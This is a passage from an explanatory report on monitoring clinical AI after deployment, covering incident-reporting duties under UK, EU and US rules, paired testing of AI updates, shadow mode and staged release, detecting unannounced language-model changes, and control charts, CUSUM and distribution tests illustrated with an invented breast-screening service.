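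A manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. It has 10 days if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously deteriorated, and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. A serious incident includes events that might have led to death or serious harm, so a series of cancers that the AI missed after an upgrade could qualify even if radiologists found every one of them. The manufacturer will usually depend on a hospital to tell it about an incident, and the deadlines don't start until it knows.

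If a manufacturer decides to correct a device already in use because of the risk of a serious incident, it must take all reasonable steps to send users a field safety notice. The notice identifies the devices, explains the risk and lists what users should do. A routine scanner upgrade doesn't trigger a notice, because the scanner's manufacturer isn't correcting a danger in its own product. It also may not know that the new images will cause errors in another company's AI.

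Hospitals also have duties, mostly under health service standards. One National Health Service standard, DCB0160, requires them to manage the clinical risks of the software they use. The Royal College interprets this as a responsibility to check that the supplier has a proper surveillance system, and advises departments to ask for the supplier's surveillance plan or a summary of it. It also tells departments to report incidents to the MHRA, whether or not the supplier does.

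### European Union: two overlapping laws

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already requires manufacturers to have a surveillance system and plan. Its time limits for reporting serious incidents are the same 15, 10 and 2 days. It puts no equivalent duty on hospitals, but it requires member states to encourage health professionals to report. National laws can go further.

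The AI Act of 2024 will add duties for both sides. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, expect the Act to class AI medical devices as high-risk. Their review gives the consensus of an expert group that the MHRA hosted. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally the manufacturer, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life.

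The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a hospital, a deployer. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the instructions for use
- give the job of oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
- monitor the system and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents
- suspend use if the system may present a risk to health or safety
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

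The deployer must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital arguably controls the data from its scanners, because it chooses the scanners and agrees to their upgrades. If it switched to a scanner that the AI's instructions didn't cover, it would struggle to put all the blame on the AI's manufacturer.

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The original text set 2 August 2027 as the date for AI in products that other European safety laws cover, including medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest. A hospital signing a multi-year contract should check the date in the final law, and could write the future duties into the contract now.

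### Do only 9% of AI devices have a surveillance plan?

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release. They take this figure from a recent review.

The likely source is *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, by Muralidharan and colleagues (2024). They read the FDA's public documents on 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found that 9.0% contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. This finding is narrower than the popular version. A prospective study follows new patients according to a design that researchers fix beforehand. A manufacturer without one could still have a plan for tracking complaints and checking performance, and the public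 documents might not mention that plan.

The figure is good evidence that hospitals can rarely learn from the FDA's public documents how a manufacturer will study its AI after release. It doesn't measure what share of manufacturers do any monitoring, and it doesn't apply to Great Britain or the European Union, where the law requires a plan.

### Should hospitals or manufacturers carry the burden?

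Regulators mostly expect manufacturers to record, announce and monitor changes. Rotalinti and colleagues report that new guidance gives manufacturers primary responsibility for monitoring and managing drift, while regulators check that they do it. A good reason for this is that manufacturers understand their models best and are usually the only ones who can retrain the AI or release a corrected version. Another is that they earn money from the product.

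A manufacturer can also pool results. One machine in the invented service takes images of about six women with cancer a month, far too few to show quickly whether the AI has begun to miss more of them. If the manufacturer combined results from 20 such machines running the same software version, it would have about 128 cancers a month. Many hospitals could do little alone. The Royal College accepts that some lack the digital tools for large-scale monitoring, and says the work needs proper funding and expertise.

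The main argument for having hospitals monitor changes is that they have information the manufacturer may lack. The hospital agrees to the scanner upgrade and holds the biopsy results, which privacy rules may prevent the manufacturer from seeing. It can also better judge whether extra flags are overwhelming its radiologists. A manufacturer has a commercial reason to look less hard for faults in its own product, so some independent checking is desirable. Hospitals may also share liability for poor care with the developer and the clinician, as Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies.

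Informal checking by busy clinicians is a weak way to monitor changes. Dolin and colleagues describe current monitoring as manual and sporadic, and warn that patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline in performance. They want formal statistical tests with known error rates, but few hospitals have the staff to design them. Harvey (2026) notes in *Sharp focus* that the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States all moved more of their oversight from approval to everyday use during 2026. He thinks patients could benefit, but only if somebody enforces and pays for the monitoring.

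Responsibilities are best divided by who has the information and who can act on it. Hospitals should record and announce every change to their equipment and data, and send the manufacturer of the AI enough results to work with. The manufacturer should test its product on new scanner software, compare results across sites and correct the AI when it fails. This is the expensive part, but the manufacturer can spread the cost over all its customers. A small hospital that had to do the same work for every AI it uses would probably do it badly or stop using the AI.

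This division leaves out the scanner's manufacturer, which knows about the upgrade before anyone else. None of the laws described above expressly requires it to warn the makers of AI that reads its images, or to give them sample images in advance. Hospitals can ask for this in their contracts, but a large buyer such as a national screening programme is much more likely to get it than a single clinic.

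## Testing an update to the AI itself

An update to the AI is easier to test than an upgrade to a scanner because a hospital can run the same stored images through the old and new versions as often as it likes. This paired test shows exactly which cases the new version treats differently. Testing a mammography machine's software the same way would require X-raying each woman twice, which hospitals don't do.

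### How a paired test works

The hospital, ideally with the supplier's help, takes five steps:

1. It chooses a reference set, which is a fixed collection of past cases.
2. It writes down the limits that the new version must meet.
3. It runs both versions on every case, with the settings that each would have in clinical use.
4. It compares the scores, flags and measurements case by case, and counts the cases that either version failed to process.
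5. It works out which decisions would change, and a clinician reviews those cases.

The last step is needed because many differences in output don't affect the patient. If the threshold for a flag is 60, a score that rises from 20 to 35 has no effect, but one that rises from 58 to 61 adds a flag.

Suppose that the invented screening service tests an update on 100 past screens from women with cancer.

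| | New version flags | New version does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version flags** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **Old version does not flag** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Each version flags 88 of the 100 cancers, so sensitivity is 88% before and after the update. A supplier could truthfully report that accuracy hasn't changed, even though the AI's result is different for 16 of the women. The eight newly missed cancers may also have something in common, such as fine specks of calcium or images from one machine, and the overall sensitivity wouldn't show that weakness.

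The service should therefore calculate two figures. The net change in sensitivity is (8 − 8) / 100, or zero. The share of cases with a changed result is (8 + 8) / 100, or 16%. *RADE* (2026), a paper on the safe use of language models, defines the second figure as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g is the outcome that a version chooses for case x. A value above zero isn't a failure, because some of the changes may be improvements, but it identifies the cases that somebody should inspect. It can't detect a change within the same outcome. If both versions flag a screen but the new one marks the wrong part of the breast, D counts no difference.

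Pairing also reduces random error. If the service compared 100 cancers from last year with a different 100 from this year, the margin of error on the change in sensitivity would be about 9 percentage points. If it ran both versions on the same 100 cancers and they disagreed on only four, the margin would be about 4 points.

### What two real updates changed

The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to a tool that finds and measures lung nodules (small spots that are occasionally early cancers) on chest CT scans. Shortly after the update, the new version reported different numbers and sizes of nodules. An internal audit then compared scans that both versions had analysed. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. They also often measured the same nodules differently, and in about 20% of patients the size difference was large enough to alter the follow-up.

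Changed measurements can also mislead doctors when they look for growth between scans. If the old version measured a nodule at 100 cubic millimetres last year and the new one measures it at 130 today, the nodule may appear to have grown by 30% when only the software has changed. Running last year's scan through the new version would show whether the nodule has grown.

The College's account is too brief to support more than a warning. It doesn't name the tool or give the number of scans, and it has no reference standard, such as an expert's count, to show which version was right. It also doesn't report how many patients' care changed.

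A second comparison comes from University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center, where an AI measures calcium in the heart's arteries on CT scans taken for lung cancer screening. A high calcium score suggests a greater risk of a heart attack. The supplier replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 across the hospital system under a predetermined change control plan, and promoted the new version as better at detecting stents (small tubes that hold an artery open). The hospital's researchers ran both versions on the same 110 scans, as Carey reports in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*.

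| | Version 1.3 | Version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stents found, of 10 known | 0 | 8 |
| Mean calcium score in patients without stents | 452.7 | 288.5 |

The update delivered the promised improvement, but the mean calcium score fell by 36%, 18 cases moved from the moderate risk category to the minimal one, and one moved from severe to minimal. The update would have passed a test that covered only that improvement.

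*Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates*, Carey's preview of the same research, reports that radiologists preferred version 1.3 in 58.2% of cases and rejected both results in six cases. The researchers concluded that version 1.4 underestimates calcium. They may be right, but neither article mentions an independent measurement, such as a specialist's manual score, or says whether the radiologists knew which version they were judging. The evidence is a trade journalist's account of a conference talk, and some details look wrong. The percentages of men and women add up to 110, and the scan dates run to 30 November 2025, the day of the talk.

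Both cases show that a hospital can find large differences using a modest number of its own scans, but they don't show how often updates cause such changes.

### Choosing the reference set

A random sample is a poor reference set for a rare disease. In the invented service, 1,000 random screens would include only about eight cancers. The service needs a recent unselected sample from every machine, to measure the flag rate, and a larger collection of confirmed cancers, to find any that the new version misses. The set should also include:

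- images from every machine and software version in use
- rare or difficult cases, such as uncommon cancers, breast implants and previous surgery
- interval cancers, because a set that contains only the cancers radiologists found will be too easy
- healthy screens from women whose next screening round was also normal
- incomplete or faulty cases, to check that the AI rejects them visibly.

Adding extra cancers to a reference set distorts some results. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, warn that such a set can measure how well an AI separates diseased from healthy cases, but its predictive values may not apply to routine work. In the invented service, 6% of flagged women (7 of every 110) have cancer. But in a reference set of 200 cancers and 800 healthy screens, the same AI would flag 175 cancers and 83 healthy screens, so 68% of its flags would be correct.

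The number of cancers in the test limits how low a miss rate it can establish. If a new version misses none of 60 cancers that the old one flagged, the service can be 95% confident that the new version would miss fewer than 5% of such cancers (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). To draw the same conclusion about each machine, the service needs 60 cancers from each, which takes almost 11 months at about 5.6 a month per machine. Rare types of cancer will never reach such numbers in one hospital, so a radiologist has to review those cases individually instead of relying on a percentage.

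A hospital can detect that something has changed after an update without labelling any cases, but to judge whether the update is better, it needs a label for each case, which is the confirmed answer against which to judge the AI. The Royal College accepts that detecting change may not need full expert review, provided that the method stays the same. A small department could therefore run both versions on several hundred unlabelled scans and ask an expert to judge only those on which the versions disagree. Cases where both versions give the same answer, right or wrong, can't show which version is better.

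The hospital should store the files exactly as the AI received them and withhold part of the test set from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the product to suit the test. The set also becomes outdated as scanners and patients change. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. The permanent set allows comparison with earlier updates.

### Setting limits before seeing the results

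The hospital should write down its limits before anyone sees the results, because people who want the update can easily persuade themselves that a difference they have already seen is acceptable. The limits for the invented service might look like this.

| What to compare | Example limit | Response if the update exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate across the service | Between 10% and 12% | Ask the supplier to explain, and check the threshold |
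| Flag rate on each machine | Within 2 percentage points of the old version | Don't use the update on that machine |
| Cancers that only the old version flags | No more than 3 in 100, with a radiologist reviewing each one | Reject the update, or ask for a correction |
| Screens that the AI fails to process | No more than with the old version | Delay the update until the supplier fixes the fault |

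These numbers are illustrative. The Royal College wants local governance meetings to set sample sizes and limits in proportion to the clinical risk and the workload. A service where two radiologists read every screening exam could tolerate more changed flags than one where only one person reads the exams with low scores. For a tool that measures, such as the nodule software, the most useful limit is one on the share of patients whose follow-up would change.

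An improvement in one row shouldn't automatically excuse a failure in another. In the imaginary two-by-two table, the update would fail the third limit because it misses eight cancers that the old version found, and finding eight others doesn't make those misses harmless. The clinical lead might still accept the update, for example because radiologists easily find the cancers it misses, but should record the reason.

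### Shadow mode

Testing on stored cases can't reveal every problem with a live system. The new version might run too slowly at busy times or fail to read a recently changed field. To test an update in shadow mode, the hospital runs both versions on real cases as they arrive but shows clinicians only the old version's results.

Over two weeks, the invented service would run about 2,000 screens through both versions. The old version would flag around 220 of them, enough to show a large change in the flag rate, even on a single machine. But only about 16 of the women would have cancer, and some of their biopsy results would arrive later. A short period in shadow mode is therefore a good way to check the technology and the number of flags, but it provides only weak evidence about missed cancers, so the reference set has to be used for that.

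The hospital must decide beforehand what to do if only the new version flags a screen. Ignoring the flag could leave a cancer untreated, but showing it to the radiologist straight away would end the shadow test for that case. A reasonable compromise is for a second radiologist to review these screens soon after the normal reading. The Royal College uses such reviews to calculate an enhanced detection rate, which is the share of all confirmed cases that the AI found and the readers missed. If the readers missed one of 16 confirmed cancers and the new version found it, the rate would be about 6%.

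Shadow mode can't show how people will react to the new results. Yousef and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure effects on clinicians' decisions or workload, or on patients' outcomes, because clinicians never see the output. Radiologists might trust a redesigned display too much, or stop paying attention if the flags become more frequent. The hospital can find out only by letting some radiologists use the new version.

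### Staged release and the old version

A staged release limits the harm if the tests have missed something. The invented service could use the new version on one machine for a month, then on two more, then on all five. The first stage would cover 800 screens and about six cancers instead of 4,000 screens and 32 cancers. During the rollout, the same radiologists would see results from both versions, so the version number should appear beside each score. A larger organisation could start with one hospital.

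The release should pause at each stage until the named person responsible for the AI has compared the results with the limits. A machine that serves older women may have a higher flag rate for that reason alone, so it is best to keep the old version running with its output hidden and continue the paired comparison.

The hospital should keep the old version available until the new one has passed every stage, and preferably for some months afterwards. It needs a working copy, the old settings and the supplier's agreement to keep supporting that version. Cleveland had no simple arrangement of this kind. Carey reports that returning to version 1.3 was "not automatic", and that the researchers were still discussing with the supplier what to do.

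Returning to an earlier version of the AI also changes its results. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that judged whether documents answered a search query. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had made correctly wrong, while Llama 3 got 21.8% of those that Llama 3.1 had made correctly wrong. The task wasn't clinical, but in a hospital too, the better the new version is, the more correct results are lost by going back. A return to the old version therefore needs its own paired test, unless the new one is causing harm and there is no time to run one.

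### When another company supplies the language model

To use these methods, a hospital must know about the update and be able to run both versions. It often can't meet both conditions with products built on a large language model, such as those that summarise records or draft replies to patients. The seller often rents the model from another company and may not know when it changes.

The model is also only one part of the product. The seller writes a prompt with standing instructions for the model. Many products add retrieval, which searches a collection of documents, such as clinical guidelines, and gives the model the relevant passages. A new prompt or a revised collection can change the answers even when the model stays the same. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports results for GPT-4 with different prompts. The model had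 to decide from interviews what had happened to patients in a clinical trial. Its overall agreement with the reference answers was 87.6% with a plain instruction and 86.0% with one that asked it to reason step by step.

The obvious precaution is to use a fixed version of the model. Many suppliers offer dated versions, which they promise not to alter, as well as a general name that always refers to the latest one. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, notes that "GPT-4" referred to a series of versions that behaved differently. A hospital's contract and inventory should therefore give the model's full dated name and the versions of the prompt and document collection. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so fixing the version only postpones the need to test its successor.

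Even a model with a dated version name may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o evaluated the behaviour of AI agents. In May 2026 the researchers measured an effect that averaged 1.18 on their scale across eight runs. When they repeated the experiment in June with the same dated version, the effect was zero in all eight runs. They inferred from these results that the supplier had changed the model without announcing it. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference, but this is a single case from outside medicine.

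A firmer solution is for the hospital to run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* recommends this as one way to reduce the risk, along with controlling the prompt and testing repeatedly. The hospital then decides when to change the model, but it must also pay for the hardware and maintain it.

### Repeating the same test questions

A hospital that can't see changes to the model can look for them by asking it the same questions at regular intervals. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* compares this with the way laboratories run control materials through their analysers. A laboratory knows what result the control should give, so a different result suggests a fault in the analyser. The panel covers how a model communicates with patients, because an update can change how it describes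 risk or when it tells someone to seek urgent help, even if its facts remain correct.

A hospital's test questions for an AI product should cover the product's ordinary work, rare emergencies and questions it should refuse. The hospital should send them through the finished product, with the real prompt and retrieval, rather than straight to the model. It could run the tests every night, before any announced update, and whenever users report something odd.

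The test suite should check the format of the AI's answers as well as their content, because a misplaced heading can break a program that reads them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports such faults in different versions of Anthropic's Claude that were given the same programming tasks. Some added explanations when the instructions called for code alone, and one wrote in the wrong programming language. In another test, one version's code passed every check, but the next day its code failed a security check. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the model, but the study was small and manual, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure.

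There is no known way to identify the cases an update makes worse without rerunning the questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs, such as a shift in the probability a model assigns to its own answer, but found none that worked for every update. Its tests included programming problems but no medical ones.

### Scoring answers that vary

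Suppose a language model recommends an urgent referral in 85% of runs and a routine one in the other 15%. Even without an update, two runs have a 25.5% chance of disagreeing (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), which happens to match the figure Guan and colleagues cite for GPT-4's radiology answers.

To account for this variation, the hospital asks every question several times before the update, perhaps ten, and records how often each answer appears. It repeats this after the update. If the share of runs recommending urgent referral falls from 85% to 60%, the model has probably changed, though ten runs of one question are too few to be sure. Across 100 questions, the hospital can compare the disagreement between two sets of runs from the old version with the disagreement between the old and new versions. If the two old sets disagree on 8% of answers and the old and new versions disagree on 9%, the update has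 made little difference. If the old and new versions disagree on 20%, someone needs to read the answers.

How to score each answer depends on its form:

- **A choice from a fixed list**, such as urgent or routine, needs only a count.
- **A number**, such as a dose, needs a range that clinicians would accept.
- **Free text** needs a checklist of facts that the answer must contain and errors that it must not. Clinicians should mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
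- **A safety-critical answer** should fail if even one run is dangerous, because an average of nine good answers and one lethal one is misleading.

A second language model can do much of the marking if clinicians check a sample of its marks. That model's version must stay fixed too, or a change in its marking will look like a change in the product. Each question should also appear in several wordings, since patients and doctors won't use the test's wording.

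### How much clinical answers have changed

Several studies have measured changes over time in how AI models perform on medical tasks. The interview study tested GPT-4 on the same data in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025, and found that its overall agreement, sensitivity and specificity differed significantly between the three dates. Because the data were the same each time, a change in the patients cannot explain the differences.

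Updates often improve some of an AI's answers and worsen others. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on 12 scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini's answer changed in seven scenarios, Copilot's in five and ChatGPT's in four. Some of the new answers were closer to medical guidelines and others were further from them. The study can't separate the effect of the updates from chance, because it used so few scenarios and chatbots' answers vary from run to run.

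*Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* found that GPT-4o's treatment recommendations for cancer patients improved from a mean score of 0.50 in August 2024 to 0.88 in August 2025, although the model's name hadn't changed. The researchers tested only four cases, which they chose for their different levels of difficulty, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that newer models were better on average, but performance varied so much among models from the same period that release date was a poor guide to which one to use. The study advises hospitals to stay on a fixed version and test again before upgrading. All these studies used models that their makers have since replaced, so their results can't be used to predict how much will change with the next update, but a paired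 test is worth running even if the update turns out to be good.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

US rules for testing updates to clinical AI are still at an early stage. On 18 August 2026 the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and creates no new duties.

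Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device manufacturer must evaluate the device itself, not just the foundation model underneath. This is sensible because the prompt and retrieval can make a good model unsafe or restrain a risky one. The FDA paper's considerations also include monitoring the foundation model for drift and unexpected outputs (National Law Review, 2026).

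Under the main proposal for handling changes, the manufacturer would measure the device's abilities against preset limits before approval, then repeat the measurements after a change to the model, prompt, retrieval or safety filters. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes how the pre-approval results could serve as a baseline. The manufacturer could also repeat the measurements periodically, ask independent clinicians to review a sample of real outputs, or use other AI systems as monitors, which would themselves need testing.

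A manufacturer can test an update only if it knows that something has changed. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that a model's developer may change the model without the device manufacturer having asked. The agency has asked the industry how to detect and control such changes, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. It also hasn't decided how closely to supervise them. The options in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before each change. A predetermined change control plan may cover some changes, but a manufacturer can hardly describe in advance an update that another company hasn't yet designed.

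Another idea is for the model's developer to voluntarily file confidential information about the model with the FDA, including commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. These commitments would be valuable, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA's concern that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

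The most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies prepare FDA applications, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release measures only one version of the model, while continuous testing can catch later failures. That is true, but this approach protects patients only if somebody does the monitoring and can stop a product that fails. Hospitals' current monitoring is too patchy to assume that this will happen.

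The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's digital health centre, wants the process to lead to formal guidance. Any guidance would apply only to products that meet the legal definition of a medical device, and Hall Render notes that some tools for clinical documentation and patient outreach may not. If a hospital builds such a tool itself on a rented model, there may be no device manufacturer to repeat the tests, in which case the hospital's staff would have to maintain and run the test questions.

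## Detecting an unannounced change from inputs and outputs

A hospital can run a paired test only when it knows that something has changed. If nobody announces the change, the first evidence usually appears in the AI's input data or output scores. The hospital can check both without labels, so it may notice a problem within days, whereas biopsy results take weeks and an interval cancer may not be found for two or three years.

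These checks show that something has changed, but finding out whether the AI now misses more disease requires an audit against confirmed diagnoses.

### Signals to record, in the order the data travel

| Stage | What to record | What it detects first | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image header | Serial number and software version | An upgrade or a new machine | Changes that leave the header as it was |
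| Arrival | Cases taken, scored and rejected | A broken feed or an incompatible machine | Faults in the cases that get through |
| Image or data | Image features, or the average, spread and age of each measurement | A change in appearance or in a test | Whether the AI reacts to the change |
| Score | The whole spread of scores | A shift anywhere on the scale | A worse ranking with the same spread |
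| Flag | The share of cases flagged | A shift across the threshold | Shifts elsewhere on the scale |
| Processing time | The typical and longest time per case | A replaced hosted model, larger files or an overloaded server | Changes that don't affect speed |

Header checks give the quickest signal of an upgrade, but they miss some changes. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that a new detector or grid (a part that absorbs scattered X-rays) can also change the images, and the software version may stay the same. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) describes a similar gap in CT, where image noise and how the scanner reconstructs images can affect an AI without showing in the header. A hospital that checks only headers may therefore see the AI's performance change without being able to explain why.

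The hospital can find missing cases by subtracting the number of exams the AI scored each day from the number each machine produced. Processing time is also easy to record. If a hosted AI that has always taken 30 seconds begins to take 50, the supplier may have replaced the model, though a slow network could cause the same delay.

Models that use patient records need these checks on every important input, including the age of the latest value. Noori and colleagues logged BEACON, a model that predicts organ failure in intensive care. Its average score before a circulatory failure fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the patient's last lactate result got older. A doctor could think the patient was improving when the score had fallen because nobody had repeated the test.

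### A control chart for the flag rate

The flag rate varies by chance from month to month. A control chart plots it over time between two limits and raises an alarm when a point falls outside them. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends such charts, which hospitals already use for other quality checks. It distinguishes common-cause variation, the ordinary ups and downs, from special-cause variation, which comes from a change in the system.

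For a proportion such as the flag rate, the usual limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the baseline rate and n is the number of cases in each point. The square root is the standard deviation (sigma), a measure of how far chance typically moves the rate. Chance alone takes a point outside three sigmas about once in 370 points.

One machine in the invented screening service has a baseline flag rate of 11% and takes 800 screens a month. Sigma is √(0.11 × 0.89 / 800), or 1.1 percentage points, so the three-sigma limits are about 7.7% and 14.3%, and 62 to 114 flags a month counts as normal. If an upgrade raises the flag rate to 24%, the machine produces 192 flags, which triggers an alarm at once. Limits like these would also have distinguished the two software versions in Aberdeen.

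The service can check weekly instead of waiting for the end of the month. With weekly points of 200 screens, the limits widen to 4.4% and 17.6%, but if the true rate rose to 24%, the first week's point would still fall outside them about 98% of the time. If the rate dropped to 3%, which would be harder to notice, that point would fall outside them about 85% of the time. Daily points are a poor idea because, with 40 screens a day, the lower limit is below zero, so the chart would not signal even if the AI stopped flagging anything.

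A steady flag rate is weak evidence that the AI is still detecting cancers, because only 7 of every 110 flagged women have cancer. If the AI stopped flagging cancers altogether but treated healthy women as before, the flag rate would fall from 11% to about 10.3%, well inside the chart's limits. The chart can detect a shift that moves everyone's scores, as new image processing tends to do, but it is nearly useless for detecting a fault that affects only women with cancer.

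A screening service can also compare the AI with its own radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial installation in which the AI's results didn't affect patients. The researchers chose a threshold from past data, then reviewed it after two weeks using the recall rate, since no outcomes were available yet. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's. This comparison helps to rule out a change in the women screened as the cause of a shift in the AI's recall rate, because such a change would probably have moved the radiologists' rate too.

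### Why each machine needs its own chart

Pooling all the machines gives narrower limits, because n is larger. For 4,000 screens they are about 9.5% and 12.5%. But pooling also dilutes a fault on one machine. Suppose the screens were shared less evenly, and a mobile unit did only 5% of them, or 200. If its flag rate jumped from 11% to 30%, it would produce 60 flags instead of 22. The total would rise from 440 to 478, or 12.0%, which is still within the pooled limits. On a separate chart for the mobile unit, the upper limit would be 17.6%, and the 30% rate would be far above it.

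Even a change affecting one of five equal machines can be hard to detect in pooled data. If that machine's flags fall from 88 to 24 a month, the pooled rate drops to 9.4%, just below the chart's lower limit. Because of chance variation in the other machines, the pooled chart would alarm in only about six months out of ten.

Pooled figures can also trigger false alarms. In the Swiss programme, scores were lower on Philips machines than on others, even after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and other characteristics of the women. If a Philips machine broke down for a month, the programme's overall flag rate would rise simply because fewer images came from machines with low scores.

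In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to compare pooled monitoring with monitoring each site against its own past data. They took the outputs of a model that uses breast MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy will eliminate a tumour, divided them among four simulated sites and inserted artificial shifts at random. Site-specific monitoring detected 86.2% of the batches with a shift, compared with 55.1% for pooled monitoring, but it also raised false alarms on more of the unchanged batches (13.6% instead of 7.3%). The experiment had only 300 test cases, and two of the sites had fewer than 15 past cases to compare with, so the exact percentages won't transfer to a screening service.

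Splitting the data by software version also matters, because manufacturers upgrade their machines at different times. If three machines have the new version and two have the old one, a difference between the groups suggests the upgrade is the cause. Pooling machines that share a version also helps when each machine has few studies. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) breaks down about 40,000 mammography studies, of which 28,655 came from Hologic machines with at least nine combinations of software. One version accounted for only 136 studies, too few to divide again by machine.

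A service should therefore chart its signals by machine and by software version. The pooled chart is also worth keeping, to detect changes to the AI itself. If a silent update raised the flag rate from 11% to 13% on all five machines, the pooled chart would usually alarm in the first month, but each machine's chart probably would not.

### Small changes that add up

A control chart treats every month separately, so it is slow to detect a small, lasting change. If one machine's flag rate rises to 13%, or 104 flags a month, the chart will take about seven months on average to trigger an alarm.

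A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess instead. For the same machine, the running total C in month t could be

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + x(t) − 88 − 8),

where x(t) is the month's number of flags and 88 is the expected number. The 8 is an allowance, half the increase that the service wants to detect, and it stops ordinary variation from accumulating. In a normal month the total stays near zero. With 104 flags every month it climbs to 8, 16, 24 and then 32. If the alarm is set at 25, it sounds in the fourth month, and false alarms are about as rare as on the control chart. A second total, with the signs reversed, looks for a fall.

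The service can also update the chart after every screen, using the logarithm of a probability ratio. To check whether the odds of a flag have doubled, it compares the normal flag rate of 11% with 19.8%, the rate that doubled odds would produce. A flagged screen adds ln(0.198 / 0.11), or 0.59, and an unflagged one subtracts 0.10. This version is quick because it doesn't wait for a week or month to end.

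Both versions of CUSUM detect gradual changes as readily as sudden ones, so an alarm is weaker evidence of an upgrade. The cause may only be that the service has started to invite older women.

### Comparing the whole spread of scores

The flag rate depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. In the next example, the flag rate stays the same although the scores have clearly changed.

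| Score | Baseline | This month |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 40% | 20% |
| 20–39 | 30% | 35% |
| 40–59 | 19% | 34% |
| 60–100 (flagged) | 11% | 11% |

Jensen–Shannon divergence puts a number on the difference. It compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2.

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares in band i at baseline and now. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In this example it is 0.041, whereas chance alone would rarely produce more than about 0.004 with 800 screens, four bands and a large baseline. A sensible alarm level depends on the number of screens and bands, and the service can find its own by repeatedly drawing random months from its past scores.

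A common alternative is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which doesn't group scores into bands. It compares the share of scores below each value in the two periods and takes the largest gap. At baseline, 40% of screens score below 20, compared with 20% this month, so the largest gap is at least 20 percentage points, and chance would rarely give more than about 5. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, this test detected both a sudden switch to chest X-rays from another manufacturer's equipment and changes in the patients' ages, and was most sensitive to the change of equipment. The model ranked cases less well after every change the researchers tried.

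Neither measure shows whether the cases now rank in a different order, and both give little weight to the few highest scores, where most of the cancers are. For rare events, Dolin and colleagues suggest the Anderson–Darling test, which is more sensitive to differences at the extremes of a distribution.

### Comparing the images

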